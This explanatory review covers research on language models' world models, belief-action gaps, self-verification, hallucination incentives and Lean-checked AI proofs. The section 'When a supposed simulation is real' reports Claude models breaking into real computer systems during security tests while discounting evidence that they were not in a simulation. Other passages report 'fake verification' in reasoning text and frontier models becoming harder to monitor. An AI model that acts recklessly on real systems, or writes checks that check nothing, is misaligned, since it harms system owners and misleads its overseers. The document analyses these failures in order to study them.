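The inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB, measures how often inputs with the same state get the same answer:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

Two pairs of lists have the same position, and each pair is compared on four tasks, which makes eight comparisons. The network that tracks position gives matching answers in all eight, so its R-IB is 1. The network that goes by the last move gives matching answers in only four, so its R-IB is 0.5.

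The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB, measures how often inputs with different states get different answers:

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

This example has four pairs and therefore 16 comparisons. The position tracker's answers differ in eight of them (0.5), and the other network's in four (0.25). Even a perfect learner can't score above 0.5 here, because the two positions have the same label in half the tasks. Vafa and colleagues rescale their measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They need both measures, since a network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB.

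The real experiments used 100 tasks with 100 examples each. A transformer whose top predictions on the five-position line were always legal had an R-IB of only 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. An Othello transformer whose top predictions were legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure, learning to predict moves had not helped.

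The networks tended to confuse Othello boards that allow the same next moves, which is understandable because they were trained to predict legal moves. This kind of confusion can even be useful. Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns in the taxi network. When the network mistakes one such intersection for another, its next turn is usually still legal, and it can often recover the right position afterwards.

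Vafa and colleagues also trained the Othello transformer to report whether black or white held more squares, which again depends only on the board. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had never learned to predict moves. Predicting the inductive bias probe's random labels may be an unnatural task for a network that represents the board square by square, because two boards that differ by one disc would have similar representations but unrelated labels. A low score on the probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no usable representation of the board.

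### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, and Newton later explained that shape by a force. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that had learned to predict planets' positions would also have learned something like Newton's explanation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' true positions.

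By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network to output the size of this force. For each system in the test they included two true values in the training examples, so that the masses were no obstacle and the network only had to account for the changing distance. They then ran a symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's answers.

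On one sample of solar systems, the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula, and none was close to Newton's. The task was feasible, because the same search found the correct law every time when a simple learning method was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which positions are close together, and it had only partly done so. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from the network's learned token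 vectors, the R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, which is hard to calculate when positions are represented this imprecisely.

One might guess that the bins were too coarse, but they were too fine for the amount of data. In a simpler one-dimensional task, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the learned map roughly followed

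1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for that. Very coarse bins aren't the answer either, because they make the predictions imprecise.

Liu and colleagues then made three changes to the training.

- They gave the network the coordinates as continuous numbers, so it no longer had to learn which positions were close.
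- They added noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. With it, the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs.
- They let the network see only the two most recent positions.

The last change matters because of how motion works. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

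r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a(t) is the planet's acceleration, which depends on the force. Two positions are therefore enough, provided the network can work out the acceleration. A network that sees a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. That is what seems to have happened. With a window of two positions, linear probes read the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999. With a window of 100, the figure for force fell to about 0.9, but the probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The network with the long window had learned Kepler's description, and it also made the better predictions.

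This reply only partly answers the original challenge. In Liu and colleagues' data, the planets all orbit a sun of the same strength, whereas the suns in the earlier study varied in mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes to read the force and didn't test whether changing the represented force changed the predictions accordingly. They didn't run the inductive bias probe either, so nobody knows whether their network could apply the force to a new task. Finally, choosing a window of two positions requires some prior idea of what the law looks like.

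Still, the two studies together show that networks with quite different internal descriptions can predict orbits very well, and that details such as input format and window length can decide which description a network learns. A network with lower prediction error isn't necessarily more Newtonian, since Kepler's description gave the lower error.

These results show little about large language models, which don't have to discover Newton's law from coordinates because it appears many times in their training data. Vafa and colleagues ran a small trial with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions along an orbit, with the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most answers were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the trial tested whether the models would recognise a law from their training data.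 All three are also now well behind current models.

### Structure learned from a prompt

Language models can also pick up the structure of a situation from the prompt, without further training. In Lepori and colleagues' word grids, for example, the models' internal activity mirrored the structure, but the models failed to apply a rule to it. Another of their experiments shows that a small change in format can stop a model from using such a representation. When four models with downloadable weights continued a random walk over the grid, they reliably named a neighbor of the last word. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply. Only a few tokens separated the walk from the answer, and the models' internal activity mirrored the grid equally well in both cases.

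Lepori and colleagues also tested two GPT-5 models and two Gemini 2.5 models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, and they could often identify the words as forming a grid of a certain size. But they couldn't reliably work out where each word belonged and then use that. These models date from 2025, and Matsutani and colleagues later showed that a few worked examples make other models rely more on a grid they already represent. The failure therefore looks more like a tendency not to use the grid than a fixed inability to do so.

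### Beliefs that don't decide the action

An agent can act badly because it is wrong about the situation, because it has the wrong goal, or because its information doesn't determine what it does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish these causes. They had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, navigate a nine-by-nine text maze in which it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole maze at every step, so nothing relevant was hidden. The model made 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts.

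The researchers used probes to estimate which state the model represented, and call this its belief. They also estimated how much it valued each state, by finding the values that best explained its moves. The belief-action gap compares the action it chose, a, with the best action given that belief:

R = max over a′ of E[g(s′ after a′)] − E[g(s′ after a)]

Here g is the estimated value of the next state s′, and E is the average over the states the model might be in, weighted by the belief. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model represents itself as being in one cell and a 20% chance that it represents itself as being in another. If going up is worth 1 in the first cell and 0 in the second, and going right is worth the reverse, then going up is worth 0.8 on average and going right is worth 0.2, so a model that goes right has a gap of 0.6.

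The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced gpt-oss-20b to act without written reasoning, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But probes identified the model's exact cell for 34.8% of unseen states before reasoning and only 13.1% after it, and their accuracy on whether the model had the key fell from 100% to 89.5%. So reasoning seems to have made the model's actions more consistent with its information without making that information more precise.

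The size of the gap depends on how good the estimated values are, and they weren't very good. In new cases, they predicted only 29% of the model's moves before it reasoned and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

Okcu and colleagues also got simpler evidence by asking the model directly about the maze. In three examples, it correctly answered that one direction was blocked but had chosen to move that way anyway. They also tracked which move it preferred as it reasoned. Its preference changed from a good move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of those cases, it still answered all six questions about its current state correctly, so it had the facts it needed to reject the worse move.

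In another experiment, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct. When the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7 at that point, the model always switched to the suggested move. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in under 10% of cases. The assertion came with no reason, and the maze in the prompt contained enough information to check it. The model's written reasoning clearly affects what it does, so a real check in that reasoning can improve its moves, but a confident mistake can make them worse.

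### Following information from the wrong case

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests whether agents' actions follow the relevant facts and ignore irrelevant details, as grounded actions should. Each test case has one decisive piece of information, such as an earlier commitment or a rule that forbids an action, and the model picks one of six responses. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B chose the right response 99.8% of the time when the prompt included the decisive information, and 3.7% of the time when the prompt left out only that information.

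Jia also tested gpt-5.4-mini and qwen3-max. Both scored 100% when they received the decisive information without the surrounding story, but this test was easy because the information included the code of the right response. When Jia replaced the decisive information with that from a different case, gpt-5.4-mini followed the misplaced information in 95.8% of trials and qwen3-max in 53.3%.

A short program then checked whether the information came from the case at hand and postponed the decision if it did not. With this check, both models followed the wrong information in only 3.3% of trials. Without it, their actions had depended on what they read, but they had often failed to test whether it applied. This failure counts against the models only to the extent that the prompts made the mismatch clear, since a model could not have tested for a mismatch it had no way to detect.

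Jia's measure also helps predict success in ordinary programming work. Six models read 300 reports of software bugs and had to name the files that needed changing, but did not have to make the repairs. Jia first predicted their successes from the usual information, including the model's confidence and the consistency of its answers. Adding the measure of whether actions followed the decisive information raised the accuracy of these predictions from 0.873 to 0.935, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

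### World models that a language model writes down

A language model can also write its model of a situation in a formal language, so that a planning program can search it and people can inspect it. Alaswad and colleagues showed with their simulator that this can work when the rules are complete. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to write such models for nine simple games. Each answer had to specify the players, the possible states, the moves and the probability of each outcome.

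The five language models produced 135 game models. An automatic audit accepted 134 of them as runnable and consistent, checking, for example, that probabilities added up to 1. Only 28 of the 134 exactly matched the researchers' reference version, even though the comparison ignored differences in naming and covered only the first three steps. The average F1 score, which combines how much of the reference a game model includes with how much of the game model the reference supports, was 0.366 out of 1.

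Mostly, the language models had added things. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's game models passed the audit, but only one matched. In a bidding game, Claude added bid amounts that the task had explicitly ruled out, and one of its versions grew to 101 states. A planner using that version could find the best strategy without error and still be playing the wrong game. The audit couldn't catch this because it tested whether each game model was internally consistent, not whether it fitted the description. Tan's weak program specifications had the same defect. Djaffal and colleagues also ran an automatic checklist of what each game model should include or avoid, and all 135 passed.

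The 28 matches probably make the language models look worse than they are. The researchers turned off written reasoning, which usually helps with such tasks. They also acknowledge that a game can have several reasonable formal versions, and all five language models did badly on the same two games. A version that divides a situation more finely than the reference loses points even if it is correct. Llama 3.3 70B, much older than the other models, had the most exact matches (nine), which suggests that the score favours simple versions. These problems with the comparison do not account for the forbidden bids.

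On nine open-ended situations, such as deciding how to share scarce resources, four of the five language models made the opposite mistake and left out structure that the researchers expected. If a safety check relies on the model, a missing option or person is more dangerous than an extra one, because the planner can't consider an outcome that the model leaves out.

### When a supposed simulation is real

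In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

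A model can compare the claim "this is a simulation" with what it observes, so the question is whether the models failed to make the comparison or made it badly. Suppose a model is 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees something that is 50 times as likely on a real system. The odds that the system is real rise from 1:99 to 50:99, which is a probability of about 34%. A model that never compares the claim with what it sees has no check. If it makes the comparison but still puts the chance of a real system at about 1%, it has given the evidence too little weight. If it arrives at 34% and carries on, the mistake is in its decision, because a one-in-three chance of breaking into a stranger's computer is a good reason to stop.

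The word "discounted" suggests that the model registered the evidence but gave it too little weight, rather than lacking a check altogether. It doesn't prove this, because a model can mention signs of a real system without those signs affecting its actions. The model in Okcu and colleagues' maze, for example, could label a path as blocked and still try to take it. One could test for a check by repeating the task in a properly isolated copy of the system, still telling the model that it is in a simulation but making the evidence against that claim stronger each time. If the model stopped only when the evidence was overwhelming, its check would be too weak, and if it never stopped, it would have no check, even if it mentioned the evidence.

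## Whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

A model can improve its answers by judging them itself, provided it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose 60% of its first answers are right, and on a second look it accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 90% of right and wrong answers alike, it keeps 54 right ones and 36 wrong ones, and the figure stays at 60%. In general,

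P(right | accepted) = ga / (ga + (1 − g)b)

where g is the share of first answers that are right, a is the share of right answers the model accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The result is higher than g only if a is greater than b. Being strict doesn't help by itself. A model that accepts 9% of its right answers and 5% of its wrong ones also reaches 73%, but it throws away nearly everything.

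The model can try again after rejecting an answer, but this helps only on questions it sometimes gets right. If it always gets a question wrong and accepts half of its wrong answers, it will accept one after two attempts on average.

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces right answers and how well it recognises them. The gap is easy to overstate, because a judge that approves everything would be correct on 60% of the answers in the example without any ability to judge. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, therefore subtract the score a judge would get by always giving the more common verdict. If 90% of the proposed answers are right, a useful judge has to be correct more than 90% of the time.

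They also distinguish gaps in computation, factual knowledge and taste. Confirming that 391 is 17 × 23 takes less work than finding the factors. Recognising a name can be easier than recalling it, and a reader can see that a page of Shakespeare is good without being able to write one. When a model checks its own factoring by multiplying 17 by 23, it does new work that can expose a mistake, but when it rechecks a birthday it has just given, it can only consult the memory that the answer came from.

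### Early evidence

Kadavath and colleagues (2022), cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that a model's internal activity and its replies to questions about its answers both give some indication of whether those answers are right. But when Kambhampati and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 criticise its own solutions to a colouring problem, the results got worse because it rejected correct solutions.

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 language datasets in two forms. In one the model wrote an answer, and in the other it had to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them, and on 7 of those 10 both models did.

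GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a text when the other options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both cases. GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own writing. It wrote a story in which friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design.

West and colleagues were comparing models with people, so these results need not contradict the usual gap. A model may recognise right answers more often than it produces them and still be a worse judge than a person who writes equally good answers.

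Since then, reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems has become a standard part of training, so models can now earn reward by checking their work. Researchers have also begun to track when each of the two abilities appears during training.

### Facts that a model recognises but can't recall

This is hard to study with real facts because nobody knows how often a given fact occurs in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts about politics, medicine, religion and other public subjects. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They stated each fact in ten differently worded sentences and fine-tuned eight models on these sentences. They used one small and one larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

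The models were trained only on statements. After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a given cure was correct, once with the right cure and once with a wrong one. All eight models learned to judge cures before they learned to name them, and for a while they judged well on facts they could almost never produce. With more training, the gap between the two abilities usually closed as both approached their maximum, though it never closed for the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, with no change to mark when the gap opened or closed.

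When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined slowly and then levelled off.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the same pattern holds in commercial models, using real facts that people write about to different degrees: S&P 500 closing values, professional basketball scores, and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor recognise the answers for the most obscure facts. They could only recognise the answers for somewhat better-known facts, and could do both for the best-known ones. Share prices reached this last stage earliest, and lottery numbers never fully reached it for any year. The gap between recognising and producing answers to factual questions therefore seems to exist only in a middle range of exposure.

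Basketball games from around 2013 fall in that range. GPT 5.4, at a low reasoning setting, gave the right score about 50% of the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. By the formula above, a model that judged its own answers this well could raise its share of right answers from 50% to 87% by keeping only those it accepted.

The true gain would probably be smaller. The researchers made the wrong scores by randomly changing the real ones by up to ten points, whereas a model's own wrong answers are ones it has already produced from memory, so it may well accept more than 12% of them. Davidson and colleagues didn't test how much the commercial models would gain from filtering their own answers.

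More reasoning didn't help much either. At higher settings, the models were about as accurate as before at producing and judging answers, but OpenAI's models accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The lack of improvement in accuracy is what one would expect if the models lack the relevant fact, since longer reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned. The smallest model in the family, GPT 5.4 Nano, declined to answer most questions about the less well-known facts, which was sensible because it almost never had the right answer. But it still judged other people's answers to these questions, and did no better than chance.

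A model may also accept facts that are out of date. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence for a fact and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer, but they still accepted the old one when asked to judge it. For the cure, this isn't strictly a contradiction, because a disease can have two cures. A test with the weekly American song charts is clearer, since only one song can hold a given rank in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that rank a week earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten.

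### Training a model to judge its own answers

Mathematics allows a cleaner test of whether practice at solving problems makes a model better at judging answers, because a program can grade both the model's answers and its judgments. For *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 in two ways, each with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

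- In generation training, the model solved problems and earned a reward when its answer matched the reference answer.
- In self-verification training, the model received a problem together with an answer it had given earlier, and earned a reward for judging correctly whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were right and half were wrong, so always saying "correct" would earn a reward only half the time. The model got no reward for solving anything.

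They then tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and had them judge solutions written by another model. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved, averaged over the six sets, and the percentage of their judgments that were correct.

| Test | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, after generation training | 20.2 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Solved, after self-verification training | 21.7 | 29.5 | 38.4 |
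| Judged correctly, before training | 45.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 |
| Judged correctly, after generation training | 46.0 | 55.2 | 68.8 |
| Judged correctly, after self-verification training | 62.3 | 65.7 | 69.5 |

Training the smallest model to solve problems barely improved its ability to tell whether its answers were right, and the same training made the middle-sized model worse at this. Models trained to check their own answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and used fewer tokens. The largest model used an average of 1,152 tokens per problem after being trained to check its answers, compared with 4,458 after being trained to solve problems.

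The largest model is a partial exception, since generation training improved its judgement by 4.4 points, nearly as much as self-verification training did (5.0 points). All three models Chen and colleagues tested are tiny by current standards, so it isn't safe to conclude that a frontier model learns nothing about judging answers from being trained to generate them.

Training a model to judge answers helps it solve problems, but training it to solve problems does much less to improve its judging. One likely reason is that judging an answer to a mathematics problem often requires working the problem out, so the model practises solving as well. Generation training rewards the final answer, so a model isn't penalised if it would judge all its answers correct.

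Better judgement helped the model choose its final answers. Chen and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each problem many times, and compared taking the most common answer with also counting the model's own verdicts. On one set of problems, Minerva, counting the verdicts lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 10.7% for the model without extra training and from 15.8% to 13.6% for the generation-trained model. For the self-verification-trained model, it made no difference on Minerva and raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three other sets. The largest gain was on a 30-problem competition, where 3.4 points is one more problem solved.

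Alternating the two kinds of training gave better averages than generation training alone for all three model sizes (22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%). Mixing both objectives into every step worked less well, and the largest model solved fewer problems (37.2%) than with generation training alone.

This result bears on the view that something outside the network must do the checking. The training reward came from reference answers, so the model's skill at judging solutions originated outside the network. But the trained model had no access to reference answers when it judged solutions to the test problems, and it still judged them better than it had before training. Both the training and test problems were mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other subjects.

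### Why models guess

A model that can partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones may still guess, because the usual marking scheme gives "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues compare a model that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain with an otherwise identical one that always guesses. Suppose a test has 100 questions worth a point each, both models can answer 60 correctly without guessing, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 10% chance of being right. The first model scores 60, while the second gets 4 of the remaining questions right and 36 wrong on average, for an average score of 64.

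If each wrong answer costs a point, the honest model still scores 60 but the guesser drops to 28. Kalai and colleagues propose a general version, in which the instructions state a confidence threshold t and each wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1, and a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper misprints it as 2), and the same model loses 0.6 points on average, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

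They want the threshold in the instructions because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A model taking a test with a hidden penalty would have to guess how cautious to be. They also want these penalties in the main tests developers compete on, not only in special tests for hallucination. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

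The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what a test rewards. How much a released model guesses depends on how closely its training follows such tests, and developers don't publish enough to determine that. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can tell to some degree which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If it were equally unsure of everything, it could respond to a penalty only by answering everything or nothing.

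### How often current models answer when they don't know

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that does penalise wrong answers. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. This is the same as setting the threshold at 0.5. The company also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it declined or answered only partially.

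Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), answering 79% of questions correctly for a net score (right minus wrong) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer to more than half.

Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. The next lowest, at 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones. A model that small can't store many of the answers, so it must be declining most of the questions. A low rate shows that a model is cautious, but readers also need to know how many questions it answers correctly to tell whether it is declining the ones it would get wrong.

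Two recent releases show that a model can get more questions right without getting better at declining the ones it would get wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September, got 67.2% of the questions right, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As shares of all questions, right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score didn't change.

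For OpenAI's models, by contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If Astra had declined questions at random, it would have lost right answers along with wrong ones, which should have lowered its accuracy. So it probably has some ability to tell which answers are doubtful, although new knowledge could have made up for some right answers it lost by declining.

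A high rate can mean that a model can't tell when it is wrong, or that it can tell and answers anyway. One could find out which by giving the model the same questions with different stated penalties for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues suggest. If it can tell, it should answer fewer questions as the penalty rises, and a larger share of those answers should be right. If the share stays the same, the model is answering less often without separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

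### Whether a written check does any checking

Reasoning models often write something like "let me verify this" before they answer. Sometimes the text that follows clearly carries out the check. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered directly, and in ten trials it said 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The excerpt they print leaves out one of the Es, which doesn't affect the count of Ds but would have made a count of Es wrong.

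A model can also write text that looks like checking but has little effect on its final answer. Early observers of models trained by reinforcement learning were impressed that the models had started to re-examine their work without anyone teaching them to. According to Chen and colleagues, later analyses, including one by Zhao and colleagues (2025), found that most of this re-examination was "fake verification" of this kind.

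However, a real check often has no effect on the answer either. If 90% of a model's draft answers are right, a perfect checker would leave those answers unchanged. Researchers have to look at cases where the draft is wrong to distinguish a real check from one that does nothing.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models would build on planted mistakes. They took the opening steps of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite them to contain errors, and asked models to continue. A model that only continues plausibly would build on the errors. Self-verification training made the model reach the right answer considerably more often, while generation training helped only slightly. A model could succeed by starting over without finding the mistake, but it would still have avoided relying on the faulty steps.

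The same experiment helps explain the shorter solutions. If a model can't tell whether its work is right, checking it again mostly adds useless text. Chen and colleagues think self-verification training teaches the model to check its work when it has probably made a mistake and otherwise to continue solving the problem.

A check might also happen inside the network without appearing in the text. Kadavath's finding that internal activity carries information about accuracy suggests that a probe could sometimes detect a wrong answer before the model gives it. But then the researcher would be doing the checking, with the probe. The model itself might leave this information unused, like the word grids in Lepori and colleagues' experiments. To show that the model uses it, a researcher would have to change the activity that signals a doubtful answer and see whether the model then rejects an answer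 it would otherwise have kept, while remaining able to do the task.

Such tests are becoming more important because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with the world

DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, but even someone who didn't know that could tell the model was guessing, because at most one of the answers could be right. Kalai and colleagues cite several methods that detect hallucinations through this kind of inconsistency.

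The method fails when a model repeats the same mistake. If the training text gave one wrong date many times, the model would probably give that date on every attempt and accept it when asked to check.

Some theories of hallucination exclude, by definition, errors that a model copies from its source. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that can occur in the kind of documents a model learned from. A model trained on Wikipedia then hallucinates if and only if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé's test of soundness also doesn't count copied errors against the model.

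Asking a second model to check an answer helps less than it would if the models made errors independently, because models learn from much of the same text. Davidson and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices. Both were usually right, but they were wrong together more than twice as often as expected by chance. If two models each misjudge 10% of answers independently, both will be wrong on 1% of them. At twice that rate, both would be wrong on 2%, so the second model would still catch most of the first one's errors.

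A model's agreement with itself is better evidence for some questions than for others. If a model calculates that 17 × 23 = 391, then divides 391 by 23 and gets 17, the agreement is good evidence, because the two calculations can go wrong in different ways and arithmetic doesn't change. But facts about people and events do change, and a model that learned who runs a company will keep giving that name after the person has left. It will also confirm the name each time it checks its own answer, until it looks the answer up or someone tells it.

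## What results in mathematics and programming show about the source of checking

Mathematics has a checker that doesn't depend on a model's memory or confidence. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, and its kernel, a small program, tests whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that people could in theory do this by hand, but generally leave it to a computer because there are so many steps.

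### What Lean does and doesn't guarantee

When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but a person still has to judge whether the code matches what its author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might state this in Lean for all natural numbers. That statement compiles, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

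People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof that had nothing to do with Fermat. Lean itself can have bugs, but Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) describes wrongly coded theorems as the real problem.

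A Lean proof also does not show that a written proof of the same theorem is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The faulty proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. The model produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so Lean verified the theorem but not the argument the model had been given.

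Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't say the paper's estimate is wrong. They argue that people still have to review the paper, even though the theorem is proved.

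### Who proposed and who checked

According to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents found the Navier-Stokes result under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Lean therefore seems to have tested a finished argument instead of guiding the search for it. Some steps changed in the translation to Lean, so passing Lean's check doesn't establish that every line of the agents' argument was right.

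In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis said that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes about

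2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a much smaller factor. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c.

OpenAI's model proposed the algorithm, and Lean checked a proof of a slightly weaker bound. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined the Lean statement and confirmed that this bound still refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). He also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Programmers usually check code by running it, but no computer could run this algorithm on an input large enough to show its advantage, so only a proof could check it.

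People are checking the written argument too. Ryan Williams recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to help him review the argument. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release.

An internal Claude model found the core algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) without human input, and the paper reports a Lean proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper's statement that the same models wrote and reviewed the Lean code and compared it with the printed proof. The headline goes too far, because Lean's kernel, not a copy of Claude, tested the logic. However, the models could miss the same errors when they judge whether the code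 matches the paper.

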